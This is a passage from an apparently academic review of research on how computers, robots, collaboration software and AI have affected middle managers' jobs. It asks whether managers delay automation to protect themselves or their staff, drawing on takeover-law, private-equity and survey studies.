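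Two of the studies explain how computers could give middle managers more to do. Klatzky (1970), who studied 53 state employment agencies, described a "cascade" in which computers take routine work off the lowest managers, their superiors notice their spare time and hand down some of their own duties, and the same then happens one level up. George (1986) found a similar spread of authority in 224 city governments but thought the lower managers had taken the authority because they wanted more of it. In the claims department, the deputies might be doing more because the head had passed work to them, or because they had taken it. George's explanation gives self-interest a much larger part, but the evidence came from questionnaires filled in by city managers and heads of data processing, not by the lower managers whose motives were in question.

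Pinsonneault and Kraemer judged that the studies showing an increase in middle managers were more numerous and more systematic than those showing a decline, and suspected that computers had probably added middle managers overall. They did not draw a firm conclusion, partly because hardly any researchers had defined "middle manager". Only one of the seven studies that pointed to a decline did so. The definition can reverse the result. For example, software might let a head of claims with four deputies cut her team leaders from eight to four, and she might then appoint a fifth deputy. A researcher who counts both deputies and team leaders as middle managers will record a fall from twelve to nine, while one who counts only deputies will record a rise from four to five.

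Their own explanation was that the result depends on who controls the computers and how routine the managers' work is. They tested it first in a company and then in city governments.

### A gas company after deregulation

The company, which they called Energy Inc., distributed natural gas and sold heating and cooking appliances. They picked it because a vice-president had to approve every major decision, including those about computers, and they expected the largest cuts in companies like that. They interviewed two vice-presidents, six department heads and seven middle managers, and checked what they heard against budgets and organisation charts.

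Until 1986 Energy Inc. had more than 95% of its market. Then the government deregulated the industry, large competitors arrived, and profits fell until 1990. Between 1987 and 1990 the number of microcomputers the company had rose by 75%, and the number of applications rose by 32%. Between 1988 and 1991 the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155, while total staff rose from 1,318 to 1,397, so middle managers' share of the staff fell from 13.1% to 11.1%.

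According to the interviews, middle managers in the company's appliances section used to look after the manufacturing data. The company installed a system that let the head of operations see the same data directly, and two years later it laid those managers off. The vice-presidents and the head of computing said that this was the plan. They wanted each department head to supervise more people, and the new systems were supposed to make that possible.

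The middle managers who lost their jobs at Energy Inc. had not chosen the systems. Department heads, one level above them, got direct access to information that their subordinates used to control. The case is a good example of what the decision-rights view predicts, but it is only one company, selected because the prediction was strongest there. A company whose middle managers controlled the computers would have been a harder test. The interviewers spoke to the executives who had made the cuts and to middle managers who still worked there, but not to those who had gone.

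Computers alone did not cause these cuts, since most of the systems involved were already running before deregulation. The vice-presidents may have kept the middle managers' jobs until then because a near-monopoly gave them little reason to cut. If so, the middle managers had been safe because nobody above them was looking for savings, not because they had protected themselves. A researcher who visited in 1985 would have found managers in secure jobs that were exposed to automation, and might well have suspected that the managers were protecting themselves.

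### Who controlled the computers in 155 cities

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997) surveyed 155 city governments for *Middle Management Downsizing*. Greater use of computers went with fewer middle managers where top managers made the decisions about computing, and with more middle managers where they made those decisions themselves. How much of the middle managers' work was routine also mattered, as the researchers had expected.

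This is the strongest result for the decision-rights view in the older literature, because the association ran in opposite directions among organisations of the same kind that did similar work. The difference is hard to explain by cost alone, since a payroll system costs about the same in two cities of similar size, whoever approves it.

But a survey that compares cities cannot show whether the computers or the staffing pattern came first. Suppose a city has always been run from the top with very few middle managers. Its top managers will control the computers, since there is hardly anyone else to do it, and they may buy a lot of them to make up for the people they don't have. The survey would then link centrally controlled computers with having few middle managers, although the computers had not eliminated anybody's job. In a city with large, independent departments, the departments might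 buy more computers because they have more managers who want them.

The result also doesn't show why the managers who controlled computing had more colleagues. They may have wanted larger units, which would be empire building. Klatzky's cascade could also explain it, because managers with spare time who take on more duties may need more people to help. A survey of headcounts can't distinguish between these explanations, since both would produce the same numbers.

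City governments are also unusual employers because nobody owns shares in them, so a manager who saves money keeps none of the savings. On those terms, the imaginary insurer's director would never automate anyone's job without outside pressure. A company with a bonus scheme might behave differently, even if it divided authority the same way.

### Two cities over ten years

Pinsonneault and Kraemer avoided part of this problem by following two medium-sized Californian cities, which they called New City and Old City, for a decade starting in 1985. They did 73 interviews in three rounds and read the cities' budgets every year.

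In both cities an elected council of five set policy, and a professional city manager ran the administration, hired and fired the department heads and controlled the budget. The head of computing reported to the city manager, so top management controlled the technology in both, but New City had more of it. By 1995 New City had 138 of the 187 types of application that might affect staffing, and Old City had 102. New City had a personal computer for every employee, while Old City had one for every three, and many of Old City's systems could not share data.

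| | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New City: middle managers** | 88 | 113 | 69 |
| **New City: operations staff** | 506 | 674 | 490 |
| **Old City: middle managers** | 88 | 94 | 71 |
| **Old City: operations staff** | 593 | 703 | 636 |

New City and Old City both grew in the late 1980s, when local revenues were healthy, and added middle managers even as they added computers. In the recession of the early 1990s, annual sales tax income fell by about 20% in New City and 35% in Old City while their populations kept growing. Both governments made cuts, and they cut middle managers more than operations staff.

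The study's 1990 total for New City may count some middle managers twice. A note to the table implies that one department had already merged into two others by then and that the figures for those two include its managers, but the total also counts them under their old department. If this is a mistake, New City had 101 middle managers at its peak rather than 113, and the number fell by 32% over the next five years instead of the 39% the study reports.

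Comparing 1985 with 1995 avoids the difficulty and leaves less that computers could explain. Over the decade, New City lost 19 of its 88 middle managers (22%) and Old City lost 17 (19%). Middle managers' share of the staff fell from 14.8% to 12.3% in New City and slightly more, from 12.9% to 10.0%, in Old City, which had fewer computers.

Computers had a bigger effect on how the cities made their cuts. In 1988 New City's police introduced a system that handled dispatching and records, and moved two middle managers from records to the front desk. A mapping system began to schedule road repairs and send out work orders, which middle managers in three departments had coordinated by hand. The city merged those departments, and by 1995 their middle managers had fallen from 58 to 31 by the study's count. The city ended the decade with about 4.5 employees per thousand residents, compared with 5.9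 in Old City, and still kept up its required services.

In Old City, the city manager's senior assistant told the researchers that "IT had nothing to do with the city's downsizing." The city had given its four water-meter readers hand-held computers and still employed four. It also had to hire a network specialist to get its new network working. The deepest cut to middle managers came in public works, from thirteen to three, although that department used fewer than half of the applications it could have used. The city contracted out vehicle maintenance, building maintenance and printing, so contractors were still doing some of the work that city staff no longer did.

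Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that money problems caused the downsizing in both cities, and that computers made it easier in New City. They suggest that in good years New City installed systems that could have replaced people, then used them to cut staff when revenue fell, though they say they have no direct evidence for this. With only two cities, they also could not separate the effect of the computers from that of New City's earlier restraint on hiring or of the recession, which hurt Old City's traditional economy more.

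New City's manager was unusually frank about his own interests. In 1990 he brought in a budget system that let department heads see their own accounts and let him watch their spending continuously. It replaced work that middle managers and other staff in the administrative services department had done by hand. He said the system allowed him to eliminate two positions, and that he hoped the cuts would "take the pressure off the council and me." He also wanted employees to think they might be next. He explained that elected officials judged people like him much more on city services than on efficiency, and that moving a few managers into front-line jobs had a far larger political effect than a practical one.

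So self-interest helped decide whose jobs went, and it worked against managers. The city manager gained by cutting the jobs of the people below him, as a chief executive with no attachment to headcount would. He also chose the system, which did not threaten his own job and gave him more to oversee. That does not amount to shielding his job from automation, since nobody argued that a computer could have run New City in 1990, and the study gives no reason to think he steered the technology away from his own work.

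### Robots that replaced supervisors

*The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) found that industrial robots in Canada did not threaten production-line workers first. Canadian firms import almost all of their robots, so Dixon used customs records to identify the buyers. Dixon then joined those records to tax data on 168,729 firms and to a government survey of 3,981 workplaces between 2001 and 2006.

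Firms that bought robots employed more people afterwards than similar firms that did not, but they had fewer managers. In a comparison of matched workplaces, doubling the stock of robots went with about 1% more non-managerial staff and about 5% fewer managers. Robot buyers hired fewer managers and lost more of their existing ones. In the survey data, workplaces with robots had about half as many managers in 2004 as in 2001, while the others had 96% as many. This gap is bigger than the earlier percentages suggest because going from no robots to some is a much larger change than a doubling.

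Workplaces with robots cut managers, but they also cut workers with trade or vocational qualifications, such as technicians and machinists. They hired more people with a high-school education or less, and more university graduates. Robots were good at precise, repetitive work that took people years to learn, but people still had to pick awkward objects off shelves. Automation did not simply move from the bottom of the company to the top, since these firms hired more of the least qualified workers.

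Dixon's explanation is that robots leave less for a supervisor to do. A robot makes the same weld thousands of times without tiring, slowing down when nobody is watching, or gaming a production quota. Managers spend much of their time checking effort and quality, so firms that need less checking need fewer managers. Software can also monitor the remaining workers. Dixon cites Amazon's warehouses, where a system tracks each worker's productivity and recommends warnings and dismissals. Firms that invested in robots also gave higher priority to measuring performance.

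This fits Braverman's account, in which a supervisor's control over the work passes into the machine and the company no longer has to pay the supervisor for it. It is less clear that firms bought the robots for that purpose. In the survey, employers with more robots rated improving quality as more important to their strategy than employers with fewer robots did, but they did not rate cutting labour costs any higher. Dixon takes this as a sign that firms did not buy robots to remove managers. That seems likely, though the question did not mention managers, and an employer might not describe a plan to get rid of supervisors as a strategy.

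The survey asked who normally chose the production technology. Doubling the stock of robots was associated with a rise of about five percentage points in the chance that the owner or corporate headquarters made this choice, and a fall of about the same size in the chance that a manager at the workplace did. Decisions about training shifted from managers to ordinary employees, so the remaining managers had lost authority both to those above them and to those below. Dixon points out that if firms had only been cutting surplus managers, the remaining ones would probably have had more decisions to make.

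This makes it hard to say whether the managers who lost their jobs had chosen the robots. If owners took over the choice of technology first and then bought machines that needed less supervision, that fits the decision-rights view very well. If managers bought the robots and lost their authority afterwards, some of them helped choose the machines that made them unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that managers protect themselves. The survey asked the question only in 2003 and 2005, and Dixon did not establish which change came first. The results also combine supervisors and senior managers in one group, so a plant director could have chosen robots that replaced supervisors without risking his own job.

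An earlier draft of *The Employment Consequences of Robots* reports that firms with robots became more likely to recruit managers from outside, so some of the managers who left were evidently replaced rather than having their jobs eliminated. A manager who had spent twenty years learning how to get good work out of a particular group of machinists may no longer have been hard to replace once the machinists were gone.

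Dixon also found that the remaining supervisors had more people under them. But the survey counted everyone below a supervisor, including the subordinates of subordinates, which is broader than the usual span of control, so the increase might come from larger teams or from larger departments. Firms also do not buy robots at random, so Dixon followed each workplace over time and compared robot buyers with workplaces of the same industry, province and year and of similar size and age. These methods would still not account for a new owner who brought new ideas about both robots and managers.

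### Software that lets teams run themselves

Robots replaced supervision on the factory floor, and software may have replaced some supervision in offices in the 2010s. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026) studied the use of programs such as Jira and Smartsheet at 3,017 listed American firms from 2010 to 2019. Teams use these programs to plan tasks, share documents and track everyone's progress. The study counted a firm as a user from the first year one of its job advertisements asked for experience with one of three such programs.

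The older studies are easier to interpret if we separate two effects software can have. It can make each manager better at supervising, or it can make staff need less supervision. Suppose a hundred employees each need two hours of a manager's time a week, and each manager can give twenty. The firm then needs ten managers. If monitoring software lets each manager do the equivalent of twenty-five hours of supervision, the firm needs eight. If a shared planning tool instead cuts each employee's need to 1.6 hours, the firm also needs eight, but in this case employees settle more for themselves.

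This distinction may explain why earlier research on office technology found effects in both directions. One study that Gulati and colleagues discuss found that firms that invested more in communication technology added layers of management. Another found that company intranets were associated with less freedom for workers, while planning and design systems gave workers more freedom and let plant managers supervise more people.

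Gulati and colleagues matched 622 firms that adopted the collaboration tools with 941 similar firms that did not. After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the other firms, a reduction of about 3% from the average share of 25.2%. Advertisements for non-managerial jobs at the adopting firms also used about 5% more words related to making decisions independently and asked for about 7% more social skills, such as teamwork and negotiation. The researchers infer that staff were now resolving among themselves problems they used to take to a manager.

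The effect is small, and there is another possible explanation for some of it. Developers were the original users of these programs, so a firm that starts mentioning Jira in its job advertisements may be starting to hire a lot of developers. Most of them would not be managers, so managers' share of the staff would fall even if the software replaced no supervision. Matching firms by size, age, profitability, number of business lines and industry reduces this problem but does not remove it. The measure of decentralisation also has a weakness, because it records what employers said they wanted from applicants, not how much they let employees decide.

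This study also defines managers somewhat differently from Leavitt and Whisler. Gulati and colleagues counted everyone in the top two of four seniority levels on online professional profiles, which includes chief executives, heads of functions and divisions, and the middle managers below them, but not first-line supervisors. Pinsonneault and Kraemer left out department heads and everyone above them, and Dixon used the numbers of managers that employers reported. These studies all found that new technology often went with proportionally fewer managers, but each defined managers differently.

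Job advertisements show that a firm used the software but not who bought it, so the study cannot show whether the managers who chose it were the ones who lost out. It does suggest how managers could have accepted it with little resistance. Across all 3,017 firms, the number of managers grew by about 2.8% a year over the decade and the number of other employees by about 4.6%. Managers' share of employees shrank mainly because firms were adding other people faster, and firms that adopted the tools hired fewer managers for each non-manager they took on. A manager who approved the software in those conditions was giving up future colleagues and could reasonably expect to keep her own job.

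## Whether owners and competition limit managers' self-protection

Economists who take the efficiency view expect owners or competitors to overrule a manager who protects jobs. The imaginary insurer's forty clerks cost $1.2 million a year more than the software that could replace them. Suppose the insurer takes in $30 million a year and makes a profit of $1.5 million. A rival that is identical except for having automated the clerks' work makes $2.7 million, so it can cut its prices by 4% and still make $1.5 million. If the insurer matches those prices, its profit falls to $300,000. If it doesn't, it loses customers. Its owners will then replace the director who kept the clerks, or the company will shrink until the clerks lose their jobs anyway.

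Competition limits managers' self-protection only if a rival has automated. If every insurer has a director who likes a large department, they all carry the same extra cost and none is at a disadvantage. The cost also has to be big enough for customers to notice. An insurer with ten times the revenue and the same forty clerks could match its rival by cutting prices by 0.4%. Where competition is weak, the pressure has to come from the owners, who need both to know what the software could do and to have the power to dismiss whoever decided against it.

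### Managers with less to fear

In the 1980s an American chief executive who wasted shareholders' money risked a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires the company against the managers' wishes. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws that made these takeovers harder. A buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's approval could not merge with the company or sell its assets for three to five years, and buyers often relied on such sales to pay for the takeover. Because managers strongly influence boards, the laws nearly gave them a veto over hostile takeovers.

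Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they are less likely to lose their jobs. A state's takeover law covers companies incorporated there, even if their factories are in other states. If a company incorporated in Delaware and one incorporated in California each had a factory in New York when Delaware passed its law in 1988, both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection. Bertrand and Mullainathan made such comparisons using census records on manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

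At the companies protected from takeovers, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so they did not grow, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers preferred a quiet life, without the trouble of closing or opening plants, because empire builders would have enlarged their companies. Managers may have raised wages to avoid conflict with staff.

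A head of claims who wants a quiet life, rather than to protect her post, headcount or control of information, would shelve the clerk, deputy and merger plans alike, because each would cause a row. This would delay automation without changing its order much. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that white-collar staff gained four times as much in wages as production workers, which may reflect some favouritism. If managers are also more reluctant to automate the work of people who sit near them, office jobs would last longer than equally automatable jobs on the factory floor. But the study did not look at automation, and it found no change in capital spending.

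The states did not pass these laws at random. Arizona's was known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the Greyhound company had all but written it, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Top managers can evidently use politics to remove some of the pressure on them. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that lobbying by a single company is unlikely to reflect the economic prospects of all the other companies incorporated in the state. Wages also did not rise significantly in the year before a law passed, but were about 1.9% higher from the second year after it. A more serious doubt is whether the laws prevented takeovers at all. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite one earlier study that found takeover attempts rose 48% less in states with such laws, and another that found little effect.

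Competition seems to have limited managers' self-protection, as the threat of takeover did. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* groups companies by how competitive their industry is. After the anti-takeover laws passed, operating performance fell significantly where competition was weak but did not change significantly where it was strong. Wages, overheads and input costs rose only in the less competitive industries. Energy Inc., which cut its middle managers only after deregulation brought in competitors, fits this pattern.

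### What new owners change

A private equity fund buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, runs it for some years and sells it. Scattered shareholders seldom know much about how a company works, but a fund can examine it closely and dismiss its chief executive. Pak (2026) reports that private equity firms now control $6 trillion in assets, and describes recent evidence that active owners have moved beyond correcting poor management to driving changes such as adopting new technology. If managers have been sparing jobs, the jobs cut after a buyout should show whose jobs they were sparing.

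Olsson and Tåg (2012), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, followed people who worked at 409 Swedish firms shortly before private equity funds bought them in 239 buyouts between 2002 and 2008. They matched each firm to a similar one that no fund had bought. On average, the buyouts did not change workers' chances of becoming unemployed over the next four years. But at firms that had been less productive than was typical in their industry, the share of routine workers who spent at least a day unemployed in a given year rose by 10.2 percentage points, nearly doubling. Non-routine workers at those firms saw no significant change, and neither did workers at the more productive firms.

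Olsson and Tåg argue that the old managers had put off automating work or moving it abroad because such decisions are difficult and unpopular, and that the new owners made those decisions. Four years after the buyout, the less productive firms had almost sixteen times as much invested in intangible assets such as software, and value added per employee had risen by 88%. These figures are less reliable than the ones for workers, because bought-out firms dropped out of the data more often than the others. Olsson and Tåg also did not observe machines taking over anyone's work. Workers whose jobs could move abroad suffered almost as much as routine workers. Most people who lost their jobs found another within a year.

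If Olsson and Tåg are right, the old managers had been protecting routine workers, as a manager who wants a quiet life would. Those managers may have been protecting themselves too, but Olsson and Tåg did not report results for managers separately. Antoni, Maug and Obernberger (2019) did, in *Private equity and human capital risk*, which covers 511 German buyouts in the same years. They expected the new owners to remove layers of management.

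Five years after a buyout, employment at the German workplaces had fallen by about 9% relative to comparable workplaces, and white-collar employment by about 12%. Antoni and his co-authors found no sign that the new owners had removed layers of management, and managers were no more likely than other employees to lose their jobs. But only 3.1% of the sampled employees were managers, so the estimates for them are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate cut. Routine workers fared no worse than others, and may have fared slightly better. Antoni and his co-authors suspect that the contrast with Sweden comes from differences in the economic environment and labour regulation.

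By the fifth year, however, the German managers' annual earnings had fallen by about €2,000 more than those of other employees, almost entirely because the managers were employed for fewer days. Antoni and colleagues think that managers found it harder to get a new job, probably because of the stigma of having lost the old one. If so, managers have more reason than clerks to fear dismissal. They may protect themselves more carefully while they can, and give in sooner when an owner threatens to dismiss them.

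American evidence also gives little support to the idea that new owners find and remove surplus managers. Herkenhoff, Lerner and colleagues (2025), in *Private Equity and Workers*, tested whether private equity funds gain by breaking unwritten promises to particular groups, including managers and top earners. Those two groups had wage losses similar to other workers'. The funds shrank less productive plants and moved high-wage workers to more productive ones.

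New owners can bring in technology without aiming to cut jobs. In *Private equity and workers' career paths*, Agrawal and Tambe (2016) used résumés from a large American job-search website to compare people whose employer was bought out with similar people elsewhere. After the buyout, the bought-out firms' workers typically spent 6 to 9 percentage points more of their time employed, including in later jobs. The gains were largest for people whose jobs computers had transformed, such as those who analyse data and solve problems, and these people also earned more in the long run. Agrawal and Tambe infer that these workers had learned skills other employers wanted, which took about 1.3 years on average. One of their examples is a supermarket chain whose new owner installed a data system for managing stock and setting prices.

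Antoni and colleagues point out that people who have left the workforce, or who never look for work online, may be missing from that website. Agrawal and Tambe's result could therefore hold for the people who adapted to the new systems while others lost their jobs. That would fit the Swedish findings, since the same investment can replace routine work and make analytical work more valuable, as Autor and colleagues' model predicts.

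The type of owner also matters. Olsson and Tåg, in *Are foreign private equity buyouts bad for workers?*, found that foreign buyouts in Sweden left workers' prospects unchanged, while domestic ones increased their risk of unemployment by a fifth and cut their income by 7%. Managers' past kindness or laziness doesn't easily explain this difference, because foreign funds have no obvious reason to protect Swedish jobs more than domestic funds do. The two kinds of fund may buy different kinds of company. *From Wall Street to Work Floor* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that the effects depend on the type of buyout, the worker's role and the country's institutions.

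These buyouts all took place before current AI, and the evidence from recent years is mostly anecdotal. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, describes a media measurement company that had about 15,000 employees in 2021, before two investment firms took it private, and about 13,000 five years later. The company is introducing AI into its work, but the totals do not show whose jobs were lost or whether AI contributed.

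### Owners who were told it didn't work

Competition helps little when owners don't know what a technology can do. Workers at soccer-ball firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, misled the owners about a new die for cutting artificial leather. The firms sell almost everything they make abroad, in markets that appear to be very competitive. Atkin and colleagues designed the die to fit more of a ball's pentagonal panels onto each sheet. It cut the cost of leather per pentagon by at least 6.76% and total costs by about 1%. The average profit margin was 8%, so adopting the die would have increased a firm's profit by more than a tenth.

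In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than a thousand balls. More than 90% of firms in the area paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. The owner would keep the savings on leather while the cutter earned less, so cutters had a reason to mislead the owner.

In September 2013 the researchers divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded the owners of sixteen firms of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. At the other fifteen, they also explained the conflict of interest and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 to show the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the thirteen offered the payments had adopted it, and none of the others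 had. The payments came to $270 per firm, while the median firm stood to save about $413 a month.

The owners could have offered this money themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that it didn't occur to them, or that changing how they paid people seemed more trouble than it was worth. This did not put them at a disadvantage to their rivals, whose cutters had the same reason to mislead their employers. One of the largest firms was an exception. The researchers had not given it the die, but it bought forty. It paid its cutters a fixed monthly salary and a bonus, so they had less to lose by using the die. A firm like that might eventually undercut the rest, but this had not happened after fifteen months.

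The experiment was small, and the people who resisted were cutters defending their wages, not managers. The die also did not threaten anyone's job. But owners could use the same remedy on managers. If the imaginary insurer's middle manager automates her ten clerks' work, she loses $50,000 and gains $30,000, so a bonus of just over $20,000 would persuade her, and the company would save $300,000 a year. She would want at least $141,000 to automate her own job, which is more than the $90,000 the company would save in a year. Bonuses therefore work best for getting managers to automate other people's jobs.

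### Managers who spare staff out of kindness

Managers may keep staff on simply because they don't want to hurt them. Keum, a management researcher, tested this on chief executives of American public companies. He estimated how much they cared about other people from their use of "we" or "they" on calls with investors, the language about employees in their annual reports, their involvement with charities, and a score for Machiavellianism. Companies whose chief executives appeared to care more produced less automation innovation. The effect on other kinds of innovation was weaker. In a laboratory experiment, he found that people's reluctance to harm employees explained the link.

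The effect was stronger at companies with financial slack, meaning spare money that gives managers more freedom. This fits both kindness and self-interest, because an empire builder also needs slack. The effect was weaker where social safety nets reduced the harm of losing a job, as kindness would predict, since a kind manager worries less about dismissing someone who will be all right. Self-interest has more trouble explaining this result, because an empire builder loses a subordinate whether or not that person gets unemployment benefit. A manager's wish for a quiet life could partly explain it, though, since staff with a good safety net may protest less.

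Pronouns are a crude measure of kindness. A company whose chief executive says "we" may develop less automation because it relies on skilled people whose work is hard to automate. The weaker effect on other innovation and the results on safety nets make that explanation less likely but do not exclude it. Keum studied companies developing automation, which is a different decision from a department head buying a ready-made system.

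A head of claims who protects jobs out of kindness would try hardest to keep staff who would struggle to find other work. Antoni and colleagues found that older employees in Germany were no more likely than younger ones to leave after a buyout, but they lost more income because they had more trouble finding a new job. A kind manager would therefore keep an older clerk over a younger one who does the same work, while a manager who only wanted a large staff would not care which of them stayed. Researchers could look for this difference, although redundancy rules that favour long service would produce a similar pattern.

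Pressure from owners and competitors takes away the financial slack that lets managers protect themselves, but managers need that same slack to protect anyone else.

### Who disciplines the chief executive

An insurer's director of claims has a superior who can overrule or dismiss her. The chief executive answers to a board that depends on him for much of what it knows, and to shareholders who may each own a tiny part of the company. Competition is a particularly weak check on whether his job should exist. An insurer that keeps forty clerks is at a disadvantage if a rival does without them, but having a chief executive puts no insurer at a disadvantage as long as every rival has one too, even if software could do much of the work.

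Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers whether owners could do without managers' judgement. Owners delegate decisions because they cannot foresee everything. A manager told to buy raw materials at a set price cannot take advantage of a fall in the market, and one told to buy at the lowest price may end up with an unreliable supplier. But where the right decision can be calculated, owners could have software calculate it continuously, under rules written into the company's charter, by-laws or a contract.

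Fagan gives the example of an email newsletter, for which software can collect the articles, send them out and take the payments without a manager. Fagan expects companies to move such routine operations into separate entities that run on detailed instructions, and thinks owners could also have machines monitor them. The remaining managers would be more like trustees looking after property than people making business decisions.

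According to Fagan, no company has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes in circumstances are impossible to foresee or fully understand in advance. The closest example in the article is International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates, which has given an AI system only an observer's role on its board.

Even if the technology were good enough, owners would need to know which decisions software can make, and the people best placed to tell them are the managers whose discretion they want to remove. A chief executive can describe his work as a series of exceptions that no rule could cover, and he may be right. Aghion and Tirole describe the same problem one level down, between a chief executive and his subordinates. Owners could reduce the problem by running the software alongside the chief executive for a year and comparing its decisions with his. A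 private equity fund that owned several insurers could go further and replace the managers with software at one of them while the others kept theirs. The fund would have less reason to ask whether software could choose its investments, because its own managers earn their living by choosing them.

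## What managers choose when AI threatens jobs

Owners depend on managers to tell them what AI can do, and managers may withhold that information if someone would lose a job as a result. Researchers used to infer this behavior from buyouts, takeover laws and old computer systems. Since 2025 they have also asked managers directly, in experiments, interviews and surveys.

### A two-minute video about job losses

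In November 2025, Merritt and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Anyone who supervised at least one employee could join, so the group ranged from shift supervisors to executives. Most already liked AI. About 70% expected their teams to use more of it over the next year, and only 13% thought it would mainly replace their employees' work.

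The researchers randomly showed each manager one of three videos, all about two minutes long with the same narrator. A neutral video, for comparison, listed facts about AI companies. A productivity video described studies in which, for example, programmers with AI assistants finished tasks 56% faster. A job-loss video cited falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI and a forecast by Ford's chief executive that AI would replace over half of America's white-collar jobs. It ended by warning that adopting AI could "displace certain roles within your team and risk unemployment for affected employees."

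The managers then said how likely they were to adopt, expand, slow or stop AI in their teams, and whether they would argue for using more of it. They also said how they would change the number of people in their team's three most common occupations if it were up to them, and whether they would argue for hiring or for layoffs.

Merritt and colleagues report the results in standard deviations, which measure roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Suppose the managers who saw the neutral video rate their plans to adopt AI at 3.8 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about one point. A fall of 0.43 standard deviations would then bring the average down to about 3.4 among those who saw the video about job losses. About two in three of them would be below 3.8, compared with about half of those who saw the neutral video.

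| Change compared with the neutral video, in standard deviations | Job-loss video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans to adopt AI** | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| **Readiness to argue for AI** | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| **Preferred staffing** | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| **Readiness to argue for more staff** | 0.00 | −0.07 |

On average, the productivity video did not change managers' plans for AI or staff, probably because most already had a favorable view of AI. It made them slightly more willing to argue for AI, with an effect of about 0.2 among managers whose teams did not use AI every day.

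The fall of 0.21 in preferred staffing means that about 58 in 100 managers who saw the job-loss video preferred lower staffing than the comparison group's average, instead of the 50 expected if the video had no effect. The fall came mostly from the Americans, whose staffing preferences fell by 0.33. The British fall of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

After watching the job-loss video, managers planned to use less AI and employ fewer people. If they had thought of AI as a cheap substitute for staff, they should have planned to use more AI. Changes in how they rated AI's benefits and risks account for about 70% of the fall in adoption plans, but for little of the fall in staffing plans. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video may have made managers more uncertain in general.

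A head of claims who reacted this way would delay automation, much like one who wants a quiet life, and would also leave vacancies unfilled. The questionnaire did not cover which work the managers would give to AI, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast companies automate than of which jobs they automate first.

### Whose jobs they had in mind

We can't tell from the experiment whether the managers feared for their own jobs or for their staff's. The job-loss video could have prompted either fear, since it described white-collar work, which includes management, as most at risk and then ended with the viewer's own team. No question covered the manager's own job. Managers who wanted less AI could choose from reasons that included cost, inaccurate output and harm to employees' jobs or roles, but none of these reasons mentioned their own position.

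Two questions came closer to measuring concern for staff. One asked managers whether ethical considerations about the workforce had become more important in their decisions, and the other asked whether firms should give more weight to employees' welfare. The job-loss video raised agreement by 0.16 standard deviations. When the researchers adjusted for this change, the fall in adoption plans shrank only from 0.424 to 0.415, so concern for staff, at least as these questions measure it, explains very little of the fall. Such concern may have mattered more than this suggests, because agreeing with a general statement about welfare doesn't show how much weight a manager gives welfare when choosing software.

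There is also little evidence that managers fear for their own jobs. In the comparison group, managers who had been unemployed, or whose relatives had, were less keen on AI. That could be because they feared losing their own jobs, or because they sympathised with others who might lose theirs.

After the job-loss video, managers who had been planning to hire cut both their AI plans and their staffing plans more than other managers did. An empire builder might cut AI plans out of worry that AI would cancel the planned growth, but would not cut staffing plans.

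Researchers could tell the two fears apart by showing some managers evidence that AI is replacing people like their subordinates, and others evidence that it is replacing people like themselves. If adoption plans fell further in the second group, managers' fear for their own jobs would be the more likely cause.

Merritt and colleagues recorded what managers intended to do a few minutes after the managers watched a video, and nobody has checked what they did afterwards. About 48% of the managers said corporate leaders entirely or mostly decided which new technologies their team adopted, so many of them could only have slowed a system down or spoken against it. Managers with more say over technology were keener on AI to begin with. We would expect the opposite if they were using their authority to keep AI out, though they could still be steering it away from their own work.

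### Reluctance when their own job is safe

Managers may hesitate to hand work to AI even when the decision does not threaten them. In Rost and Stephany's experiment, German managers, mostly chief executives, were less willing to use AI instead of a junior for tasks that called for judgement, such as interpreting information or handling complicated enquiries. The researchers sent questionnaires to 11,748 firms in manufacturing and the information economy in the summer of 2026 and analysed replies from about one in eight.

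Managers with standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, rated their likelihood of using AI at 3.21 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average for complex tasks was 0.54 lower, below the midpoint of 3. Managers were more willing to use AI if their firm already used several kinds of it or they often used it themselves.

Rost and Stephany also asked managers how important it was for a person to review the AI's results. The average rating was 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks and 0.15 higher for complex ones. So managers wanted human review even for tasks they were fairly willing to automate.

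Before reading about the tasks, about 31% of the managers said they expected their firm to hire fewer juniors over the next two years because of AI, and 25% expected it to hire fewer experienced people. 6% expected it to hire more juniors, and 10% expected it to hire more experienced people. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced staff, but their data did not support this.

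The expected cuts were much more common at firms whose revenue had fallen in the last quarter and was likely to fall again.

| Share expecting AI to reduce hiring | Juniors | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms with falling revenue** | 42% | 41% |
| **Firms with neither a steady rise nor a steady fall** | 29% | 23% |

At the struggling firms, managers were about as likely to expect cuts in hiring experienced staff as in hiring juniors. We would expect this if companies with money to spare protect their senior people. But the comparison rests on fewer than 140 struggling firms, and Rost and Stephany had not planned it in advance. More of these firms expected substantial cuts in hiring juniors (16%) than in hiring experienced staff (10%). The "experienced staff" category includes skilled workers of every kind, most of whom have no say over technology.

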